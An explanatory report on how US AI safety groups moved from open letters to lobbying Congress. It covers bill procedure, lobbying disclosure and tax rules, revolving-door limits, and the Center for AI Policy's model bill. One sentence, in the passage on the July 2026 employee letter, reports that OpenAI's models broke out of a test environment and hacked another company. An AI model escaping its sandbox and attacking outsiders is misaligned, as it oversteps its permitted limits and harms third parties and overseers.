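# How AI safety groups moved from open letters to professional lobbying in Washington

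## How does an outside group get a proposal into a bill in Congress?

AI safety groups are non-profit organisations that campaign mainly on catastrophic or other large-scale risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 they were best known for open letters. By 2026 several had registered lobbyists, former congressional staff on the payroll and complete draft bills to offer lawmakers. They do most of this work in Washington because Congress can set national rules for AI developers and override state laws. They follow the same procedures, disclosure rules and tax rules as groups that lobby on farm subsidies or drug prices.

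Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives (435 voting members) and the Senate (100). A bill becomes law when both pass the same text and the president signs it. Only a member can introduce a bill, so an outside group has to find one who will introduce its proposal. Groups reach members through congressional staff.

### The staff who handle a proposal

A legislative assistant covers a handful of subjects for one member, so the assistant who covers AI may also cover transport and trade. The assistant meets with outside groups, reads bills and recommends what the member should do. The legislative director supervises the assistants, runs the office's legislative work and decides which ideas fit the member's priorities well enough to be worth the member's time.

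Committee staff work for either the committee's chair or the senior member of the minority party. They know their subject better than most aides in members' personal offices can, and they prepare hearings, draft the committee's bills and negotiate the wording. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the agenda and can usually keep a bill from moving.

Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers turn instructions from members and committees into statutory language. An outside group cannot instruct these lawyers, and even if it supplies a finished model bill, they will normally rework it to fit existing law.

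### An invented proposal, from memo to law

Suppose a group wants developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a federal agency within a few days. The group first writes a one-page memo to a member of Congress explaining what goes wrong now, who would have to report what and to whom, and what it wants the member to do.

The first meeting is likely to be with staff. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause frontier AI development, has a *US Lobbying Guide* for volunteers. In it, the organiser Felix De Simone tells them to allow four to six weeks to get a meeting and to expect it to last about thirty minutes. He suggests leaving a two-page summary and making a specific request, such as asking the member to co-sponsor a bill. The staffer will probably say they can't speak for the member, and De Simone advises writing again two weeks later. Professional lobbyists do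 much the same, with better contacts. Staff may also welcome their help, because Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a shortage of AI expertise on Capitol Hill.

A sponsor who sits on the committee that will receive the bill can press the chair for a hearing much more effectively than a sympathetic member elsewhere can, and a second sponsor from the other party makes the bill harder to dismiss. The best choice of sponsor also depends on how the bill is drafted, because its wording affects which committee receives it. If incident reports go to the Commerce Department, the bill will probably go to the committees that oversee commerce or science, while the homeland security committees have a strong claim to it if the reports go to the government's cybersecurity agency.

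Once a member agrees, the assistant sends instructions to the Legislative Counsel. The lawyers reply with questions left open in the memo, such as what an "incident" is, whether a near miss counts, which developers the duty covers, what the penalty is for not reporting, and whether the federal duty replaces state ones. The sponsor may circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing the bill, and companies and trade associations then send in their edits too.

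Introducing the bill is easy. The member files the text, and the bill gets a number and goes to one or more committees. No one else in Congress has to support it or act on it.

Most bills stop in committee. To advance, the incident bill needs the committee chair to schedule a markup, often after a hearing. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. In each recent two-year Congress, members have introduced well over ten thousand bills, and a few hundred have become law. The rest lapse when the Congress ends, mostly without anyone having voted against them.

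A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control in the House. In the Senate, debate on most bills can continue until three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, vote to close it, so 41 senators can block a bill even though final passage takes only a simple majority. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested bill needs votes from both. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and therefore needs only a simple majority. Senate rules confine it to provisions that change federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way, so a reporting duty would be hard to pass this way.

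The bill then goes to the president, who can veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and it rarely does.

Given those odds, sponsors of small bills look for a larger one that is going to pass anyway. The usual candidate is the annual defence authorisation, which sets policy for the military and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Our incident duty could enter it in several places:

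- in the chair's opening draft, before the armed services committee meets to amend it;
- as an amendment in that committee;
- as an amendment on the floor of either chamber;
- in the closing negotiations, where the leaders of the two armed services committees reconcile the House and Senate versions.

The leaders of the committee that ordinarily handles the subject generally have to agree, so a chair who declined to hold a markup can refuse again.

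Attaching the reporting duty to the defence bill makes it harder to vote against, because a senator who dislikes the duty would have to oppose the whole bill to stop it. The bill still faces the 60-vote threshold and a possible veto. President Trump vetoed the bill for fiscal year 2021, and Congress overrode him. Attachment also gives the group less control over the provision. Negotiators can cut it in the final week of negotiations without a recorded vote, or narrow it to fit the defence bill, so that a duty on all large developers might become a duty on defence contractors, or a study.

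### What lobbyists have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires employers of paid federal lobbyists to register. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the filings, defines a lobbying contact as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on behalf of a client, on subjects that include federal legislation. Every employee of a member, a committee or the leadership is a covered official, so talking to a legislative assistant counts as much as talking to a senator. Merely asking for a meeting does not count, and neither does testifying to a committee.

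A person is a lobbyist if they are paid by a client, make more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. These activities include the research and planning behind the contacts. For an employee of an AI safety group, the client is the group itself.

A person must meet every part of that definition to count as a lobbyist. Suppose one employee of our invented group meets Senate staff several times but spends only 15 per cent of her time on lobbying. A colleague spends 25 per cent of his time writing the memo but never contacts anyone in government. Neither is a lobbyist, so the group need not register, however much the work costs. (The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the same example with two lawyers at a firm.) If she spent 20 per cent of her time on lobbying,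 she would be a lobbyist.

The other threshold for registration is financial. Since January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has been exempt if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less a quarter. An outside firm is exempt for a particular client if its income from that client is $3,500 or less a quarter. An organisation that exceeds its threshold has 45 days to register. The $16,000 includes all staff time spent on lobbying, even by people who aren't lobbyists, and any fees to outside firms. Adding a group's reported spending to the reported income of the firms it hires therefore counts some money twice.

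Registered organisations report every quarter, within 20 days of its end. They list:

- the general issue area and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- which chambers and federal agencies their lobbyists contacted;
- the lobbyists' names and, for new ones, government posts that fall under the Act from the past 20 years;
- total lobbying income or expenses, to the nearest $10,000 once they reach $5,000.

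That list leaves out which members or staffers the lobbyist met, how often or when, and whether the lobbyist was for or against the bill. A report that names the House, the Senate and an incident-reporting bill could reflect one phone call to each chamber or sixty meetings. Reports also leave out unpaid volunteers and, under the Act's definitions, spending on appeals to the public.

The totals are also less comparable than they look, because charities may report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which does include public appeals and lobbying of state legislatures. Two groups with the same total may have spent the money on quite different activities.

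### How much a non-profit may lobby

Tax law separately limits how much some groups may lobby. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the two categories that matter most here. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organisation may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. Gifts to it are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, but it may lobby without a spending cap. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, lobbying may even be its sole activity. It may also do some campaign work, so long as that is not its primary activity. Some advocates run both kinds of organisation.

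By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what a charity does. The IRS applies this vague standard case by case, looking at time (including volunteers' time) as well as money, and a charity can lose its tax exemption for lobbying too much in a single year. Most charities can instead choose a numerical test under section 501(h) of the tax code, though private foundations and churches cannot. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had done so.

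For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes, the sum runs as follows.

| Slice of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2,000,000** | | **$250,000** |

The official schedule in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the limit at $225,000 plus 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, which also comes to $250,000. The Treasury rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *26 CFR § 56.4911–1* (2011), allows no more than a quarter of that, or $62,500, to be spent on appeals to the public.

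If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 above its limit, or $12,500. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150 per cent of the limit, or $375,000 a year, over four years.

The share of its budget that a charity may spend on lobbying falls as the charity grows. Our $2 million group may spend 12.5 per cent. At $17 million the allowance reaches its ceiling of $1 million, just under 6 per cent of the budget, and doesn't rise with further growth. A large charity that wants to lobby heavily therefore has a practical reason to also set up a 501(c)(4).

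### Open letters, briefings and lobbying

Much of what AI safety groups do in public is not lobbying in the legal sense. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) defines lobbying for charities that use the numerical test. A communication with legislators or their staff is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. To count as lobbying, an appeal to the public generally must also urge people to act, for example by calling their senator.

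An open letter that asks AI companies to stop training larger models is not lobbying. For tax purposes, a letter does count as lobbying if it asks readers to tell Congress to pass the incident-reporting bill, though a published letter is not a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A charity under the vaguer default standard has less freedom to make public appeals because, as Chung notes, appeals on general policy positions can count as lobbying even when they mention no bill.

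An educational briefing might explain to staff how AI incidents happen and what is known about reporting schemes in aviation. It may even favour mandatory reporting and still qualify as non-partisan analysis under the tax rules, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for listeners to reach their own view. A presenter who ends by asking "will your boss co-sponsor?" has begun to lobby, even if the bill hasn't been introduced, because "specific legislation" includes specific proposals that nobody has introduced. The one-page memo at the start of our example was lobbying from the day the group handed it over, unless it answered a committee's written request for technical advice.

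Time spent on groundwork, such as preparing a neutral briefing, also counts towards the 20 per cent threshold for disclosure if the group intends to use the work in later lobbying contacts.

### Waiting periods for former members and staff

People who have worked in Congress know which staffer handles which issue and what objections a committee chair is likely to raise, so organizations that lobby like to hire them. Federal law and Senate rules make some of them wait before they can lobby their former colleagues.

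Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after they leave office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*. Former House members may not lobby either chamber for one year, Roll Call reported in *House Ethics reminds members and staff of rules for life after Congress* (2019).

The bar for House staff is much narrower and depends on pay. It applies to aides who earned at a rate of $130,500 or more for at least two of their last twelve months, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024). For one year, they may not communicate on anyone else's behalf with an office that employed them during those twelve months. The committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026)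 keeps the threshold at $130,500.

The Senate is stricter. Its senior staff may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year after they leave. Lower-ranking staff from personal offices may not lobby their former office for a year, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Post-Employment Restrictions Quick Reference* (2020).

Under the House rule, a well-paid aide who leaves a House committee to join our invented group can't call that committee for a year, but she can call other House offices and the Senate on her first day. She can also advise colleagues on what to say to the people she used to work with. A legislative assistant who earns $80,000, which is below the pay threshold, can call his old office immediately. Before leaving, an aide above the threshold must notify the House Ethics Committee within three business days of starting serious job talks, and must step aside from any matter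 in which the future employer creates a conflict of interest.

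## What did the open letters achieve, and why did some advocates turn to lobbying?

In the spring of 2023, two AI safety groups published open letters within ten weeks of each other. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014, asked AI companies to stop training larger models for six months. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Congress held several AI hearings that spring and summer, but it is hard to separate the letters' effect from that of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

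### The call for a six-month pause

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute also asked governments for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research, among other measures.

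More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time the press reported it. The broadcaster DW listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and staff at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, among the signatories. The count passed 30,000 within six months but grew little after that, and stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

Few of the signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.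 The paper was not peer reviewed, and the signatories who replied may differ from those who didn't. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down.

The companies did not pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did tell senators on 16 May that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, the same length as the pause in the letter, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. But Altman also testified that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it, so the company's ordinary schedule could have produced the same gap.

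There is a better case that the letter affected Congress. One of the three witnesses at that hearing was Gary Marcus, a New York University professor emeritus who had signed the letter, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", then asked each of them for two or three rules, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models. By August, almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives had appeared at hearings and briefings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*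 (2023).

Tegmark counts the Senate hearings among the letter's effects, but he offers no evidence such as a senator or committee aide saying that the letter prompted them. Bloomberg Law attributed the congressional activity to the AI boom and described the May hearing as Altman's first appearance before Congress since ChatGPT's launch. Altman had also dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before he testified. The letter seems likely to have made some politicians more comfortable raising the subject, which was Tegmark's stated aim, but Congress would probably have held AI hearings in 2023 without it.

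The case that the letter affected legislation is weaker still. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute listed what had happened since the letter, including hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. The same release quoted Marcus as saying, "No new laws have passed." The European Commission had proposed the EU law in 2021, two years before the letter.

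### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less. In a statement it released on 30 May with *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at release. They included Altman and the heads of two competing developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though no leader of Meta signed. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the world's most cited computer scientists, also signed.

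The sentence proposes no policy and sets no deadline, which is probably why the heads of competing companies could all sign it. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming eccentric.

Some observers suspected other motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and nearly all critics of the two letters complained that the letters neglected harms AI was already causing.

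The signatories made no promises, so the statement can't be judged by whether they kept them. In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to work with the White House on AI safeguards. The agreement was not clearly a result of the statement, since Meta's leaders had not signed it and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. The statement also did not prompt Senator Kennedy's question about AI killing everyone, which he asked two weeks before it came out.

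Pollsters later turned the sentence into a survey question. In July 2023, YouGov put it to 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, and 70 per cent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates the same question in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. *Measuring the Machine*, which treats the two 2023 letters together, cites a survey of 2,407 Americans by the research group Rethink, in which 59 per cent supported them. Both national polls came from organisations that wanted AI risk on the political agenda. Agreeing with a sentence in a survey also requires no trade-offs, so the figures are weak evidence of how voters would rank AI against other issues.

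### Fifty to seventy meetings with congressional staff

Advocates also used the statement in meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath on the online forum LessWrong, describes one early attempt. Akash worked at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft the one-sentence statement. He at first doubted that another open letter would do much good, but later judged the statement more than a hundred times as valuable as many of his other projects.

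In the spring of 2023, Akash was helping the center respond to a Commerce Department agency's request for comments on AI accountability. He began to wonder what policymakers would think of his ideas for licensing advanced AI, so he asked other people in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and the few who had hadn't discussed AI risk. Akash later explained that most people in the field did research, and that before GPT-4, many thought they would look strange if they raised the risk of extinction with policymakers. He consulted between ten and twenty people about going to Washington. Most thought the work was important and neglected, but one prominent figure told him not to go.

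He went anyway, in May and June, and had about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers. He got them largely by sending a short mass email to aides who handled technology policy, and he doubted that any other subject would have brought so many replies. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, the junior aides who usually answer constituents' mail. He also met two members of Congress through their staff.

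After the center released its statement, he mentioned it when he introduced himself. Some staffers then asked about extinction, but many wanted to know what a large language model was, what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many also asked whether he had draft legislation, which he didn't. He said that in hindsight he would have brought some, along with a one-page summary instead of the center's comment of more than 20 pages.

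Akash thought the meetings went well, though he noted that staffers are polite and would not have told him if he had wasted their time. Some sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, which is better evidence. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a major part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, but it was more common for staffers to be relieved that someone else was working on it.

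One commenter objected that Akash had never used the words "committee" or "chair". The commenter argued that a fifth of the members of Congress hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that the easiest offices to get into belong to the weakest members, whose aides are there to make visitors feel heard.

The commenter is right about committees, because their chairs are powerful. Akash agreed, and replied that committees matter most to anyone trying to pass a particular bill. This is also why the number of meetings is weak evidence of influence. An advocate who seeks meetings by mass email meets only the offices that reply, and Akash does not say how many of the members he reached sat on a committee likely to handle AI bills.

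The objection matters less for the trip itself, because Akash had no bill to pass. He wanted to raise awareness, learn what offices were thinking and get reactions to his licensing ideas, and ordinary members' offices could help with all three. A group also needs such offices later, to find sponsors. The commenter's figures on power were guesses, and he or she allowed that the balance might have shifted. Akash and the commenter agreed that forming relationships with a few sympathetic staffers had been most useful. Akash introduced several of them to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, a new group, and then helped the group draft legislation.

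### The new groups of 2023

By autumn, several other organisations had opened in Washington. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on three of them for Semafor:

- The AI Policy Institute, which the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, published research and polls. It said it had already met two dozen lawmakers and planned to start formal lobbying soon.
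- Americans for Responsible Innovation was co-founded by Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment. He said he was paying for it himself.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing research in late September. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

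The Center for AI Safety had also just registered its first federal lobbyist, less than five months after it published its statement.

The founders mostly explained their work by describing the technology and their own ambitions. Colson said his group focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and asked what would happen if someone scaled GPT-4 up by a factor of a billion. He thought such a system could destabilise the world, and his group wanted "political solutions". In a job listing, Gastfriend's group said it aimed to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted to reduce risks from the development and use of frontier AI.

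None of the advocates told Matsakis that they had given up on open letters, but some people behind the letters said it was time for something else. When Albergotti asked Tegmark in September whether the world needed another letter soon, Tegmark answered that his institute and others had already published specific proposals and that policymakers now had to act. Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

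Demand from Congress probably mattered at least as much as disappointment. Lawmakers were holding hearings, and their aides were asking for bill text. Advocates and other groups that spoke to Bloomberg Law in August also feared that Congress would stop paying attention to AI if the issue became partisan or the 2024 elections distracted lawmakers.

### Letters after 2023

The Future of Life Institute did publish another letter, within about five weeks of Tegmark's answer. Written with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, it asked for three specific US policies, including licensing of AI. Two years later the institute returned to a broad demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September 2025 but made public in October, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.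 By August 2026, 134,015 people had signed it, more than four times as many as had signed the pause letter.

In July 2026, AI company employees published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, 1,171 in one early count, wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also signed.

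Some headlines described the employees' letter as a call for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the employees wanted the means to slow down later and took no position on slowing down now, which he thought was one reason so many signed. They also wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagreed about the size or timing of the risk could still sign.

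OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, but the letter came out only about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman, in a podcast interview the same day, suggested slowing AI development and connected the idea to the incident. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause. The letter may have made it easier for the companies to say these things publicly, but it did not give them the idea.

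### What a letter can do that a lobbyist cannot

When people inside AI companies sign a public letter, a staffer can check their names rather than rely on a lobbyist's claim that many are worried, and employees can see how many of their colleagues agree. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed in July 2026, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge", which means that people know others share a concern and know that the others know it too. Private meetings with one office after another can't produce this common knowledge, which matters when each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone.

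A signature is also more persuasive when it goes against the signer's interests. A lobbyist is paid to make the case, while an AI researcher who asks for limits on the field might be giving something up. The employees who signed in July 2026 were giving up less than it seems, because Anthropic's chief executive also signed and OpenAI endorsed the idea. And since the employees asked for tools that would apply to the whole industry, no company would put itself at a disadvantage by supporting the request.

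Open letters attract many signatures partly by leaving out details that might divide the signatories, but a bill has to include them. The July letter does not name the agency that should do the work, set a budget or define "automated AI development". A senator who liked the idea would still need someone to settle these points before the Legislative Counsel could draft a bill.

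## What happened to the first group built around a complete AI safety bill?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to settle such points before a senator asked about them. Four volunteers, none with political experience, launched it in June 2023 to press Congress directly for binding AI safety laws. In April 2024 it published a complete model bill. It was almost out of money by May 2025 and closed that year.

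### Was it the first such bill?

In a May 2025 fundraising post, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, claimed that neither Congress nor any other organisation had matched the group's model bill. This claim is too broad, because several detailed proposals came earlier.

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) published a framework that would require registration and government safety audits for AI systems showing early signs of dangerous capabilities, but it did not draft the framework as a bill. Senators introduced a full federal bill, S. 3312, the same year. The version that the U.S. Congress (2024) later printed has sections on certifying "critical-impact" AI systems and on enforcement. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take safety steps before release, according to Zvi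 Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*. Outside groups can sponsor bills in California, and a California State Assembly analysis lists three sponsors for SB 1047, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

CAIP seems to have been the first advocacy group to publish a complete federal bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. The closest bill Green-Lowe could find in Congress was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which senators introduced eight months after CAIP published its own. He noted that it dealt only with misuse for weapons of mass destruction. CAIP did draw on earlier work. Its web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) ties the bill to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted widely among government offices, non-profits and AI labs.

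### Who the bill covered, and what they had to do

CAIP announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024. In the announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives" to deal with the risk themselves. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

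The bill sorted AI systems into tiers, with the two lowest initially separated by the number of operations in a system's final training run. Below 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, a developer had no duties. Above that, the developer had to register a training plan in advance, giving the system's purpose, the location and the maximum computing power, and then test the system every month. If the system scored 80 per cent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it.

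Such a system then counted as "high-concern", as did any system with a capability that posed a major security risk and any system at or very near the frontier of AI development. Most of the bill's requirements applied to this tier. The bill gave a new agency a year to define a still more dangerous tier and 30 months to set deployment rules for it.

A company with a high-concern system would have needed four permits: for its computing hardware, for training, for holding the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and for deployment. Each permit would have covered only what the application described, so the company would have had to apply again if it added substantially to its hardware, gave the model new features or opened it to a very different set of users. Developers of systems for specialised tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have used a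 form of less than two pages.

The agency would pick three judges at random for each case, and they would have 60 days to decide. They would score an application to train a model partly on whether the company could predict the model's capabilities and would stop training if its predictions proved wrong. For deployment, they would look for evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably do what its developers intended, and for a way to monitor it and shut it down. They could also demand outside audits or insurance. A company that lost could go to an appeals board and then to court.

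Mowshowitz liked the bill overall but disliked its scoring. The bill set no passing score, so a company could spend heavily on a model and then be refused permission to release it. An applicant's reputation also counted, which would let officials favour companies they knew. He also objected that the appeals protected companies from wrongful refusals, when he thought wrongful approvals were the greater danger. And although the bill promised fair consideration to models with openly published weights, he couldn't see how one would pass, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model that anyone can download.

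Under the hardware provisions, the agency would have tracked high-performance AI chips. CAIP's 2025 revision would have required wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter to file a report, and the largest data centres to meet cybersecurity standards and check who their customers were. CAIP did not ask for a pause, but Green-Lowe reasoned that if the government ever decided to halt some AI development, it would lose months finding out whom to order to stop, because it had no list of the country's data centres.

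The bill's civil liability rules were about as strict as possible. Developers could be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of several parties at fault. Both the government and private parties could sue. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen the model's failure to behave as intended. The bill also set criminal penalties, including 10 to 25 years in prison for knowingly training a system after the agency had refused a permit. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, which Mowshowitz thought would encourage people not to apply.

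The new agency was to be called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, and the Senate would confirm the choice. The agency could hire faster than most of the government and pay 50% more for many positions. Its senior staff could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving.

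CAIP's bill also gave the agency unusual protection from Congress and the courts. Normally, when Congress overturns an agency's rule, the agency can't reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a new rule counted as different if it changed a single important threshold or penalty by 20 per cent. Even Mowshowitz wanted that provision removed.

Finally, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, cut off access to hardware or order a general moratorium.

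### How people received it, and the 2025 rewrite

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, said the bill was the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with a record of getting things done in politics to read the bill without preparation. The acquaintance called it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but said that creating a new agency, rather than using an existing one, was a serious mistake.

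Some sympathetic readers wanted the bill to go further. Jules Robins, the only other person who read it at Mowshowitz's request, thought some of the penalties were too light. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* complained that CAIP had written the bill as if only America could build advanced AI.

A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to make it more "Republican-friendly", as Green-Lowe put it. The Center for AI Policy (2025) released the revision on 29 April 2025. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would do most of the checking, and a smaller federal office would review their work before issuing a deployment permit. Private parties could sue only as a group, and only if the group had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe estimated that the policies CAIP championed would cost the government about $60 million a year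 and the industry $1 billion a year. On its *Model Legislation* (2025) page, CAIP invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text.

### How CAIP worked, by its own account

In just under two years, CAIP had 406 congressional meetings, held 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. It also published 14 research papers, 122 blog posts and 70 issues of a newsletter with more than 2,000 subscribers. These figures come from Green-Lowe's fundraising post, so he had every reason to present them well.

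CAIP met new staffers at happy hours and panels on subjects the staffers already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education. Its lobbyists then followed up with half-hour meetings. In February 2025, CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Staffers often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals, so it kept in touch with industry, open-source developers and copyright holders.

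Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, but his own total of 406 meetings seems too low for that. CAIP had held around 80 meetings about the bill by April 2024, which leaves at most 326 for the next 13 months, or about 75 a quarter. Congress has 535 members' offices, not counting committees. CAIP could have met quarterly with a well-chosen list of offices, but not with most of the aides who handled AI.

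The organisation had about six full-time staff on average and reached its full strength of ten only in January 2025. Three people worked on government relations, including Brian Waldrip, a former legislative director to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey, a former technology adviser to a Democratic one. For part of the time, Green-Lowe ran the organisation, wrote the model bill and raised the money himself.

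CAIP's budget for 2025 was $1.6 million, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Legis1, a website that covers lobbying, counted $483,720 in reported lobbying spending from December 2023 to March 2025. That total is only a rough guide, because the site attributes a larger sum to one of CAIP's lobbyists.

Green-Lowe said three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington norms. None of the bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers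 are. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed it.

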